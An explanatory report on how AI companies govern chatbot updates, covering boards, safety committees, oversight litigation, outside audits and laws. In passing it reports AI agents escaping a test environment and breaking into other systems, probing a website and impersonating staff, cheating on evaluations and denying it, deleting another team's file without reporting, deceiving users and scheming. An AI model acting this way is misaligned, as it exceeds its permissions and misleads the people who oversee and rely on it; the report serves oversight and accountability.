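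More evidence came out in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director at the time of Altman's dismissal, said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year beforehand. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported that Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" on the stand.

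Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom they had paid at least $300,000. Schizer said that a board could not accept the release of a model without a safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe. Molo had asked him to assume the facts behind this opinion, so his testimony is not evidence that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review.

The court did not settle whether Murati, Campbell or the former directors were right. A nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims on 18 May 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The witnesses' testimony deserves some weight because they gave it under oath, but they were describing events more than two years old, and several of them had fallen out with Altman.

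The directors may have used their strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, because they no longer trusted the information that their other powers depended on. That power failed too when most of the staff sided with Altman. He returned within days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first the committee included Altman and could only make recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI's announcement (2024). That September, OpenAI made the committee independent of management and gave it the authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

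OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists four members of the company's Safety and Security Committee. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The others were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had been reviewing the plan, and each obtained commitments in return for not objecting. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

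- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The chair cannot be a director of the for-profit company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors get.
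- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

On safety and security matters, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists this restriction and a power to halt a release.

The power to halt a model that meets the thresholds matters most for chatbot updates, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not cover flattery or emotional reliance and the committee could still stop an update over either. Soon after the agreements, Kolter said the committee's concerns included people's mental health (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel …*). However, OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security", so a manager could argue that an overly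 flattering tone is a matter of product quality rather than safety.

Kolter refused to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. At the 2026 trial, he testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, called this testimony encouraging but noted that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. The delays could have lasted days or months, for reasons ranging from a missing document to a failed test.

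The coalition also found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Four part-time directors without staff would have trouble checking what managers tell them. Most of the four also sit on the board of the company they oversee. According to the critics' scorecard *OpenAI Report Card*, all 11 of the nonprofit's directors serve on both boards except Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026.

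A security incident raised doubts about how much directors are told. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A team at OpenAI had noticed agents communicating on an improvised message board as early as May but had not understood its significance. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

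### Would the GPT-4o update have reached the committee?

In 2024, OpenAI promised that its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for "major model releases". The April 2025 update to GPT-4o probably did not count as one, since it kept the model's name and OpenAI reserved system cards for "big new launches" at the time. It could still be read as one, because OpenAI described its changes to GPT-4o's personality as major updates. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account of the decision to release the update does not mention any director.

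OpenAI also promised to give the committee reports on monitoring after release. The committee could have learned about the flattery from these reports, but OpenAI decided to withdraw the update only two days after finishing the rollout.

If managers had briefed the committee anyway, they could fairly have reported that the update had passed its safety evaluations, that users preferred it and that some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. Most directors would probably have let it go ahead. They could have done more good months earlier, without knowing about any particular update, by asking why OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when its own Model Spec discouraged it.

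Sending every update to the committee would not be the best solution. Everyday chat changes about every five weeks, with other updates in between, so directors would soon start approving minor updates without reading much about them.

It would be more practical to notify the committee before a release only when managers overrule expert testers or an important safety score gets worse. Minor changes, such as shorter answers about the weather, would not require notice. Under this rule, the committee would have heard about the GPT-4o update because of the testers' objection, GPT-5.1 Instant because it did worse on emotional reliance, and the August 2026 release of GPT-5.6 Sol because it did worse on self-harm.

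Managers can also stop an update themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had not quite met the standard for staying within its authorised task or for telling users what work it had done (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The model was also more deceptive than the previous version, although it had improved on laziness.

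This is the clearest public case of OpenAI prioritising a model's behaviour over a launch date. Jain gave the explanation, and it is unclear whether the committee took part. OpenAI also did not mention the committee when it announced that it had delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release. *Safety overview* (2026), which OpenAI published with that model's launch, does not mention it either. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether directors influence these decisions or hear about them after managers have made them.

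### Boards at Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve companies' safety frameworks a median score of 20% for governance. A company that adopted the best governance commitment found in any of the frameworks would have scored 75%. This gap was larger than in any other area, but it should be easier to close than gaps in testing, because other industries already know how to assign responsibility for risk.

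Only Anthropic described something like a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, scoring 75% on that criterion, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who could tell a board whether staff follow the framework.

The table compares who makes safety decisions with who can replace the directors if they do a poor job.

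| Company | Who makes the main safety decisions | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company leaders, subject to the nonprofit's safety committee | The nonprofit's board |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, for a majority of the board |
| Google | Internal safety councils and executives | Alphabet's shareholders, with most votes held by its two founders |
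| Meta | A leadership team | Shareholders, with most votes held by Mark Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Company managers | SpaceX's shareholders, of whom Musk is the largest |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed it in 2023 to hold a special class of shares that would eventually let the trustees elect most of the board. If Anthropic kept this design when it went public in November 2026, investors who dislike the cost of a delayed release can't simply vote in a new board majority.

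In 2023, Anthropic said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. A public offering could make such a change harder, because scattered investors are difficult to organise, or easier, because a determined investor could buy shares on an exchange.

The Trust is also far removed from everyday updates. Its main power is to choose directors, who then oversee the executives who approve Anthropic's Risk Reports. Anthropic's safety policy did not require anyone to refer the 2026 Claude Code changes to the board. A board could reasonably leave a word limit to managers, but it should want to know that users had been reporting a decline for a month.

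Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers plans for potentially dangerous models to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed that year to create a board committee for risk and compliance and to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years. It did so to settle a shareholder lawsuit about antitrust law, which had little to do with AI safety.

Under Meta's framework, a leadership team decides whether to release a model. A 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required Meta's board to have an independent privacy committee. This shows that a regulator can make a company give its directors a specific job, much as the attorneys general did at OpenAI. But Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and controls most of the shareholder votes, so Meta's directors can't credibly threaten to remove him.

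Musk has similar control over xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. An independent board might have asked who tested the July 2025 update to Grok, but that would have meant questioning the founder's own project. At the trial, Campbell agreed under questioning from OpenAI's lawyers that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

### The duty of oversight

Shareholders can sue directors who fail to oversee a company, though they seldom win. The main rules come from Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are incorporated. If a company pays $200 million to people harmed by its chatbot, a shareholder could bring a derivative suit, a claim on the company's behalf, and ask a court to make the directors repay the company.

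The duty takes its name from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them important information. He called a claim that they had failed to do so "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Later rulings require the plaintiff to show more than carelessness. The directors must have either made no good-faith effort to create such a system or had one and knowingly ignored its warnings.

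In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Blue Bell had managers responsible for food safety and had undergone government inspections, but the complaint alleged that the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems.

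The comparison with AI companies is fairly close. Anthropic depends on Claude much as Blue Bell depended on ice cream, so its directors would struggle to argue that serious harm to users was a side issue. A large company such as Alphabet could more plausibly argue that one chatbot update was too small to need the board's attention.

In 2023, a court extended the duty of oversight to officers in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's. It allowed a claim against the company's former head of human resources to proceed, holding that officers must watch for problems in their own areas and report serious ones upward. Plaintiffs must still show bad faith. The court later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded to the warnings.

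This ruling could matter more for updates than directors' duty does, because officers are much closer to decisions to release them. Suppose a head of product learns that an update encourages some users to stop taking their medication. If she deliberately keeps this from the chief executive and the board, a shareholder would have a plausible claim against her. If she reports it and her superiors release the update anyway, she has probably done her duty.

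### Why oversight claims usually fail

Before suing on a company's behalf, a shareholder normally has to ask the board to sue. To skip this step, the shareholder must give specific reasons why at least half the directors could not judge the request fairly. The shareholder must usually do this before getting access to the company's internal emails, and many cases fail at this stage.

Courts also give directors wide freedom to take business risks. They are more willing to consider an oversight claim when directors ignored possible violations of the law, but no law dealt specifically with flattering chatbots in April 2025. OpenAI's directors could also point to a safety committee, briefings and a published framework. This oversight system may have missed the GPT-4o update, but that is very different from having no system. As legislatures adopt specific rules for chatbots, directors who ignore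 violations will be in a weaker position.

Claims that survive dismissal can lead to large settlements. Boeing's directors settled a claim over the crashes of two 737 MAX aircraft for $237.5 million, after a judge found it plausible that the board had failed to monitor safety. Current and former directors of Meta settled claims over users' privacy for $190 million. Insurers often pay such settlements, which weakens the threat to individual directors.

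SpaceX's directors face less pressure from these rules because the company is incorporated in Texas. Texas law lets a public company require shareholders to own up to 3% of its shares before they bring a derivative suit. SpaceX was worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading, so a 3% stake would have been worth over $60 billion.

### Which records would matter

Shareholders in a Delaware company can inspect some of its records before they sue. Since the law changed in 2025, they have mostly been limited to formal documents such as minutes and papers prepared for the board. At this stage, they therefore probably couldn't see OpenAI's Slack channel about sycophancy, but could see a board paper that summarised the testers' concerns.

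For an important update, the most useful records would show:

- which version the company released, when, and who approved it
- the test results, along with the minimum scores that staff had set before seeing them
- any objections from expert testers, in their own words, and why managers overruled them
- what managers told directors and when
- what monitoring found after release, and who decided whether to roll the update back

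The Blue Bell case shows that thin board records are dangerous, because the plaintiff there relied on minutes that recorded no regular discussion of food safety. A company's lawyers may still worry that detailed records will give plaintiffs proof that directors ignored a warning.

Good records also protect directors who make a reasonable decision that turns out badly. Suppose a committee reads that an update has tripled the share of bad answers about self-harm. It asks how large the live experiment was, approves the release and requires a new report within two weeks. Even if the update then harms someone, a shareholder would find it very hard to prove bad faith. A committee that received the same figure at three meetings and never asked about it would be much easier to sue.

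## Outside audits and tests

A board can learn about an update from outsiders as well as from its own managers. An outsider may test a model before release, check whether the company follows its own procedures, or test the public chatbot without asking permission. People call all three "audits", but each requires different access and produces different evidence.

| | Pre-release test | Process audit | Public test |
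|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Early access to one or more snapshots, sometimes with safeguards switched off | Policies, release checklists, records of decisions and interviews with staff | The same access as any customer |
| Usual time | A few weeks | Months | As long as the researchers choose |
| What comes out | Test results, often summarised in the system card | An opinion on whether the company did what it said it would | Scores that anyone can compare |
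| Who usually pays | The company, a government or donors | The company | The researchers' employer or donors |
| Who may publish | Depends on a contract, which is usually confidential | The board gets the full report and the public gets a summary at most | The researchers, unless the company's terms of service restrict testing |

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the chatbot flatter users, shows why the differences between outside checks matter. An outsider who tested the model for flattery before release could have caught the problem. A process auditor might have found the expert testers' objections in the records, but could still have concluded that OpenAI had followed its procedures, because those procedures let managers overrule the testers. Researchers could have measured the flattery in the public chatbot, but only after people had started using it.

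### Testing before release

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluators get the same access as ordinary users. Companies can strongly influence when outsiders test an unreleased model, what they test and whether they publish the results. Some system cards don't name the outside evaluators.

Even so, Brundage and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and its American counterpart have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

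In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. It found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that snapshot. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card and said that it had seen similar behaviour itself and had since dealt with the cause. But it relied on its own tests of later snapshots to show that the final model was no worse than its predecessors, so the card gave readers no independent assessment of the released version.

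Contracts can also limit what outsiders publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before it published its assessment of GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team has begun to receive "employee-like access" at Anthropic and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

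Testers have to check that a model didn't cheat to get its score. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all the UK institute's evaluations of models' capabilities. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in the institute's cyber tests cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. If testers read only the final scores, they may credit a model with an ability it doesn't have.

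Outside tests can also cause incidents. In October 2026, AI agents probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated staff during an alignment evaluation that involved another company, Trajectory Labs. The agents didn't reach any private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. A company that gives an outsider a powerful model to test needs to check the outsider's security too.

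### Gray Swan's public tracker

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, in December 2026. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. The company keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

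| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The large gaps between scores are informative, but the small ones may not be. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the others would score 0.8%. If it cheated at the same rate on a second scenario, its score would double to 1.6%.

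The results also show that a good score for one model is weak evidence about another model from the same company. If Google switched an alias from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 4 Hydrogen, an agent built on that alias might cheat more than twice as often, even though its developer had changed nothing.

The tracker's sycophancy benchmark may be its most useful part for everyday chatbots, since several of OpenAI's recent system cards no longer give sycophancy its own heading. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on this benchmark. But the tracker is organised by model release, so a score may no longer hold after the company changes a system prompt or router. Each chart has a measurement date, which is worth checking first.

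### Four levels of assurance

One auditor may reach a favourable conclusion after three weeks with an API, and another may reach the same conclusion after a year reading internal records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such audits. Their cost estimates are rough, and their dates for the top two levels assume large investments soon.

| Level | Time | Main access | Estimated cost | When feasible |
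|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions through an API, with safety classifiers on or off; some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| 2, moderate | Months | Deeper access to key systems; samples of logs; release records; interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | All weights and training data; authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
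| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At level 1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. They might report that in three weeks they found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and check whether staff followed the release rules. This can expose carelessness or selective reporting, but probably not a determined fraud. Level 3 should catch most concealment. Level 4 would have to work even against a company that was trying to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying an arms control treaty.

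They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 2 is the first that would help much with chatbot updates, because auditors would read the release records and confirm that the company was serving the model they examined. The proposed audits would also cover emotional dependence, psychosis and self-harm, most of which fall outside OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

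Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and could get more work if audits became standard. These contributors also know from experience how little access evaluators usually get. The paper acknowledges that its plan has a serious gap because nobody has yet agreed on detailed criteria for auditors to apply.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the accord has four layers: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published dates it had agreed with the companies.

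Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the companies' promises. By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. In a weaker promise, it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review its compliance.

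The accord sets no date for auditors to finish, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31 with a firm that starts work the following summer. Neither Stan nor *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, mentions any required qualifications for auditors, minimum access or duty to publish. Anthropic describes the pledge as a commitment to work with "auditors or evaluators", so a company might be able to satisfy it with pre-release tests alone, without letting anyone check its procedures.

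According to Reuters, one purpose of the controls is to ensure that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This is a sensible response to recent incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, but a company could meet this standard and still release a chatbot that flatters people into bad decisions. Microsoft, which serves OpenAI's models through Azure with its own content filter, is not on the list of signatories.

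The accord could still be useful. Auditors will ask for documents, and companies that lack them will have to start writing them. A board committee that meets to review compliance will find it harder to claim later that it was never told about a problem. Public companies would also take a legal risk if they falsely told investors they had complied. But the accord itself creates no penalty, and the EU's code of practice already specifies when companies must use external evaluators.

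### An audit of last month's chatbot

Suppose an auditor finishes examining a chatbot on 1 March, when the product name is an alias for snapshot A. On 1 April, the company rewrites the system prompt, and later that day it moves the alias to snapshot B. The table shows which of the auditor's conclusions still hold.

| Conclusion on 1 March | After the new prompt | After the move to snapshot B |
|---|---|---|
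| Snapshot A can't help a novice make a biological weapon, even without safeguards | Probably still sound | Says nothing about B |
| The chatbot rarely flatters users | Needs a new test | Needs a new test |
| The safety classifier catches 95% of dangerous replies | Needs at least a spot check | Needs a new test |
| The company followed its release procedure for A | Still true | Still true, but not evidence that it did so for B |
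| Nobody can change the live prompt without a second reviewer | Still sound if the control is unchanged | Still sound if the control is unchanged |

The conclusion about biological weapons still holds under the new prompt because a good tester has already tried many prompts to find the most the model can do. A conclusion about the model's everyday manner depends much more on the prompt. The classifier hasn't changed, but it may miss dangerous replies that a different model words differently.

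Brundage and colleagues call this problem configuration drift. They propose attaching conditions to every conclusion, such as the model version, the safety settings and the product through which people use the model. The company would warn auditors about upcoming changes. If a material change broke one of the conditions, the certificate would automatically lose its status or drop to a lower level until someone reviewed the change. In the example, the March report would remain as a record, but the company could no longer use it to advertise the chatbot.

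As with a company's own review rules, someone has to decide which changes are material, and the paper acknowledges that there is no consensus. Customers would soon ignore suspensions if every prompt edit suspended the certificate, but if only a new model did, the certificate would stay valid after the kind of change that made Claude Code worse in 2026. A reasonable rule would be to suspend only the conclusions that a change could plausibly affect. A prompt edit would then suspend the conclusion about flattery but not the one about biological weapons.

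### Repeat audits, process audits and continuous testing

Repeating the audit after every update is impractical for a chatbot. The everyday version of ChatGPT changes about every five weeks. If an auditor began a three-week audit on the day of an update, the report would describe the current chatbot for only the two weeks before the next update. One such audit a year would cover about 4% of the year. Auditing all ten or so updates a year would cost $3–6 million at level 1 and still leave users with an unaudited version 60% of the time. The company could close that gap by holding each update until its audit was finished, but this would delay every fix by three weeks.

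The findings of a process audit stay valid longer than those of a test of the chatbot itself, because procedures change more slowly than chatbots. The auditor would examine how the company makes changes, then check a sample of them to see whether each got the required tests and approvals. If a company makes 200 changes in a year and ten skip review, an auditor who examines 30 at random has about an 81% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and one who examines 60 has about a 97% chance. This works only if the list of changes is complete, so the auditor must also compare it with the software's own records.

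A process audit might have prevented xAI's July 2025 failure, because an auditor could have asked whether the company's new prompt reviews also covered code that supplied old instructions. It would have helped less with the GPT-4o update, since OpenAI ran its planned tests but had no release test for sycophancy. To find that gap, an auditor has to check whether the tests match the company's stated goals, not just whether the company completed each step.

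Outside audits require goals specific enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could prove or disprove. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which is especially hard to measure. For a chatbot update, a company could at least promise not to release any version that scores below a fixed minimum on self-harm tests, which an auditor could check in an afternoon.

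Continuous testing is the fastest of the three ways to catch a change in behaviour. Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot the same 200 prompts every night, and it normally flatters the user in ten of its answers. If an update raises that to 20, the auditor has good reason to investigate the next morning, because chance alone would produce a count that high on fewer than one night in 200. The main costs are running the prompts and grading the answers.

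But nightly tests, like other short, fixed tests, miss harms that develop slowly and faults that nobody anticipated. They also can't show whether anyone approved a change to the chatbot.

A frequently updated chatbot is probably best checked by a yearly process audit, with nightly tests between audits. Only new models, major new tools and changes flagged by the nightly tests would get full pre-release tests. Brundage and colleagues divide the work similarly, into periodic reviews of governance, reviews triggered by releases and incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

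### Independence, secrecy and cost

If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Forbidding payment for favourable results removes only part of that reason, since an auditor who wants to be hired again may still soften its report. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the company to fund the audit.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 people, calls for outside evaluators to keep full editorial control and have no other significant commercial business with the AI company they examine. Accenture might not meet the second condition, because it has a large partnership with Anthropic to sell and use Claude. But it is big enough not to depend on Anthropic's fees, which may give it more freedom to criticise than a small nonprofit.

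In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the employment check in AEF-1, the forum's formal standard, misses people who recently worked for the company or are considering a job offer from it. He also objects that donors to evaluators can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These objections are fair, but a strict ban on former employees would exclude many of the few people who know how to do the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting former employees handle narrow technical tasks while someone else leads the audit.

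Donations can also threaten an auditor's independence. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of the organization's 2025 revenue came from personal donations by Anthropic employees and another 6% from personal donations by OpenAI employees. In other fields, auditors often treat getting 10% or 15% of their fees from one client as a threat to independence. The comparison is imperfect, because these were unrestricted gifts from individuals and Transluce had not carried out any paid evaluations. Still, more than a third of its income came from people whose wealth may depend on the two companies, which readers can take into account only because Transluce published the figures.

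Secrecy about audits is partly justified by the same security and competition concerns that limit what companies publish about updates. Auditors can work on the company's premises or its monitored computers, give the board the full report and publish a summary that they confirm is fair. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them can train on them. These concerns don't justify hiding the auditor's name, the dates, the snapshot examined or who paid.

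A company that serves hundreds of millions of people can afford a level 1 audit, but a small one might not be able to. The shortage of qualified auditors may limit audits more than cost does. If six large companies all hire auditors by 31 December, they will compete for the same few specialists, and some may settle for a firm with more expertise in accounting than in chatbots.

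## Legal duties that a change can trigger

Most outside audits of chatbots are still voluntary, but some laws require a company to examine or report an update. For each proposed update, a compliance officer has to determine whether the company must assess it before release, report to a regulator, publish anything or notify users. The answer usually depends on whether the change is "significant", "substantial" or "material", and few of the laws set a numerical threshold for these terms.

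| Law | What sets off the duty | What the company must do | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | A change that undermines the company's reasons for accepting a model's severe risks | Reassess the model and update its safety report | Before release, if the change is deliberate | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Digital Services Act | New functions likely to have a critical impact on a very large platform's risks | Assess the risks | Before release | 6% of worldwide turnover |
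| EU Digital Content Directive | A change that makes a consumer service worse in more than a minor way | Notify users and let them cancel | Reasonably in advance | Set by each country |
| UK Online Safety Act | A significant change to a covered service | Carry out a new risk assessment | Before the change | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish a transparency report | By release | $1 million per violation |
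| California's training-data law | An update that materially changes how a system works or performs | Post a summary of the training data | Before release | None of its own |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same as SB 53 | The same as SB 53 | By release | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| California SB 243 | None; the duty is continuous | Keep a working protocol for suicidal users | Always | Damages to injured users, at least $1,000 per violation |

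The maximum penalties differ widely. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million under the AI Act and €2 billion under the Online Safety Act, while California's maximum penalty for a missing report is $1 million.

### How large a change has to be

California largely lets companies decide when a change to a model requires disclosures. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), and applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), these developers must each publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they decide when a model is "substantially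 modified enough to require disclosures".

OpenAI could therefore define a modification as substantial only if it makes the model more dangerous, so a change of personality would never count. The attorney general might still persuade a court that the term has an ordinary meaning that a company cannot narrow. A large developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to keep the definition loose.

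An update can also bring a model under SB 53 for the first time, because later training counts towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then releases updates that each add 3 × 10^24. The fourth update takes the total past the threshold, even if it changes the chatbot no more than the first three did.

A separate California law uses a much broader test. Before a company releases a substantial modification to a generative AI system, it must post documentation about the system's training data. The law counts any new version or update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, including the results of fine-tuning. Many ordinary chatbot updates would qualify, but the company has to disclose only information about the data, not how the chatbot's behaviour has changed.

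The European Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold for when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes legally responsible for the result. A modification reaches it by using a third as much computing power as was used to train the original. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this mainly covers fine-tuning. Rewriting a system prompt involves no training, so it could never reach the threshold, however much it changed the chatbot's answers.

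Britain's regulator, Ofcom, instead gives companies a list of factors to consider. A change is more likely to be significant if it affects a large share of users, affects children or other vulnerable people, alters the risks the company has already identified, or makes a safety measure less effective. This approach suits chatbots better than a compute threshold because a small edit can reach every user at once. It is also less predictable, since lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a particular edit is significant.

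### Updates that need an assessment before release

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of them. Providers must evaluate these models and reduce "systemic risks", which can include harm to public health as well as disasters such as a biological attack. The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can do this. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

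A company that follows the code sends the EU's AI Office a safety report on each covered model, with its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined those reasons. Examples include further training that materially changes the model, new tools, a large increase in the computing power used to answer, and a serious incident. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the updated report.

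The code also generally requires companies to use independent outside evaluators. A company is exempt if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. Many chatbot updates should qualify for the second exemption, since they score no higher than their predecessors on tests of dangerous abilities. An update that only makes a chatbot more flattering could also qualify, unless the company treats flattery itself as a systemic risk.

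The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The Digital Services Act covers the service rather than the model. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their risks every year once the Commission has designated them. They must also do so before introducing functions "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks, which include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

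Grok is the clearest chatbot case because it is built into X, which the Commission designated in 2023. In January 2026, after Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, the Commission opened an investigation that covers whether X had assessed Grok's functions before adding them. ChatGPT's position has been less clear. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of its search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold, and that autumn the Commission was considering whether to designate ChatGPT. Even for a designated service, a prompt edit that changes a chatbot's manner is hard to call a new function. X could plausibly have argued that it needed to cover the faulty Grok update of July 2025 only in its next yearly assessment.

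Britain's Online Safety Act has a lower trigger, since it applies before "any significant change" to a service's design or operation, but it was written for social media and search engines. Ofcom applies it to chatbots that search the web and to services where users share chatbots or their output. A chatbot that only talks to one person at a time and doesn't search the web can fall outside the Act. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap by extending the Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots.

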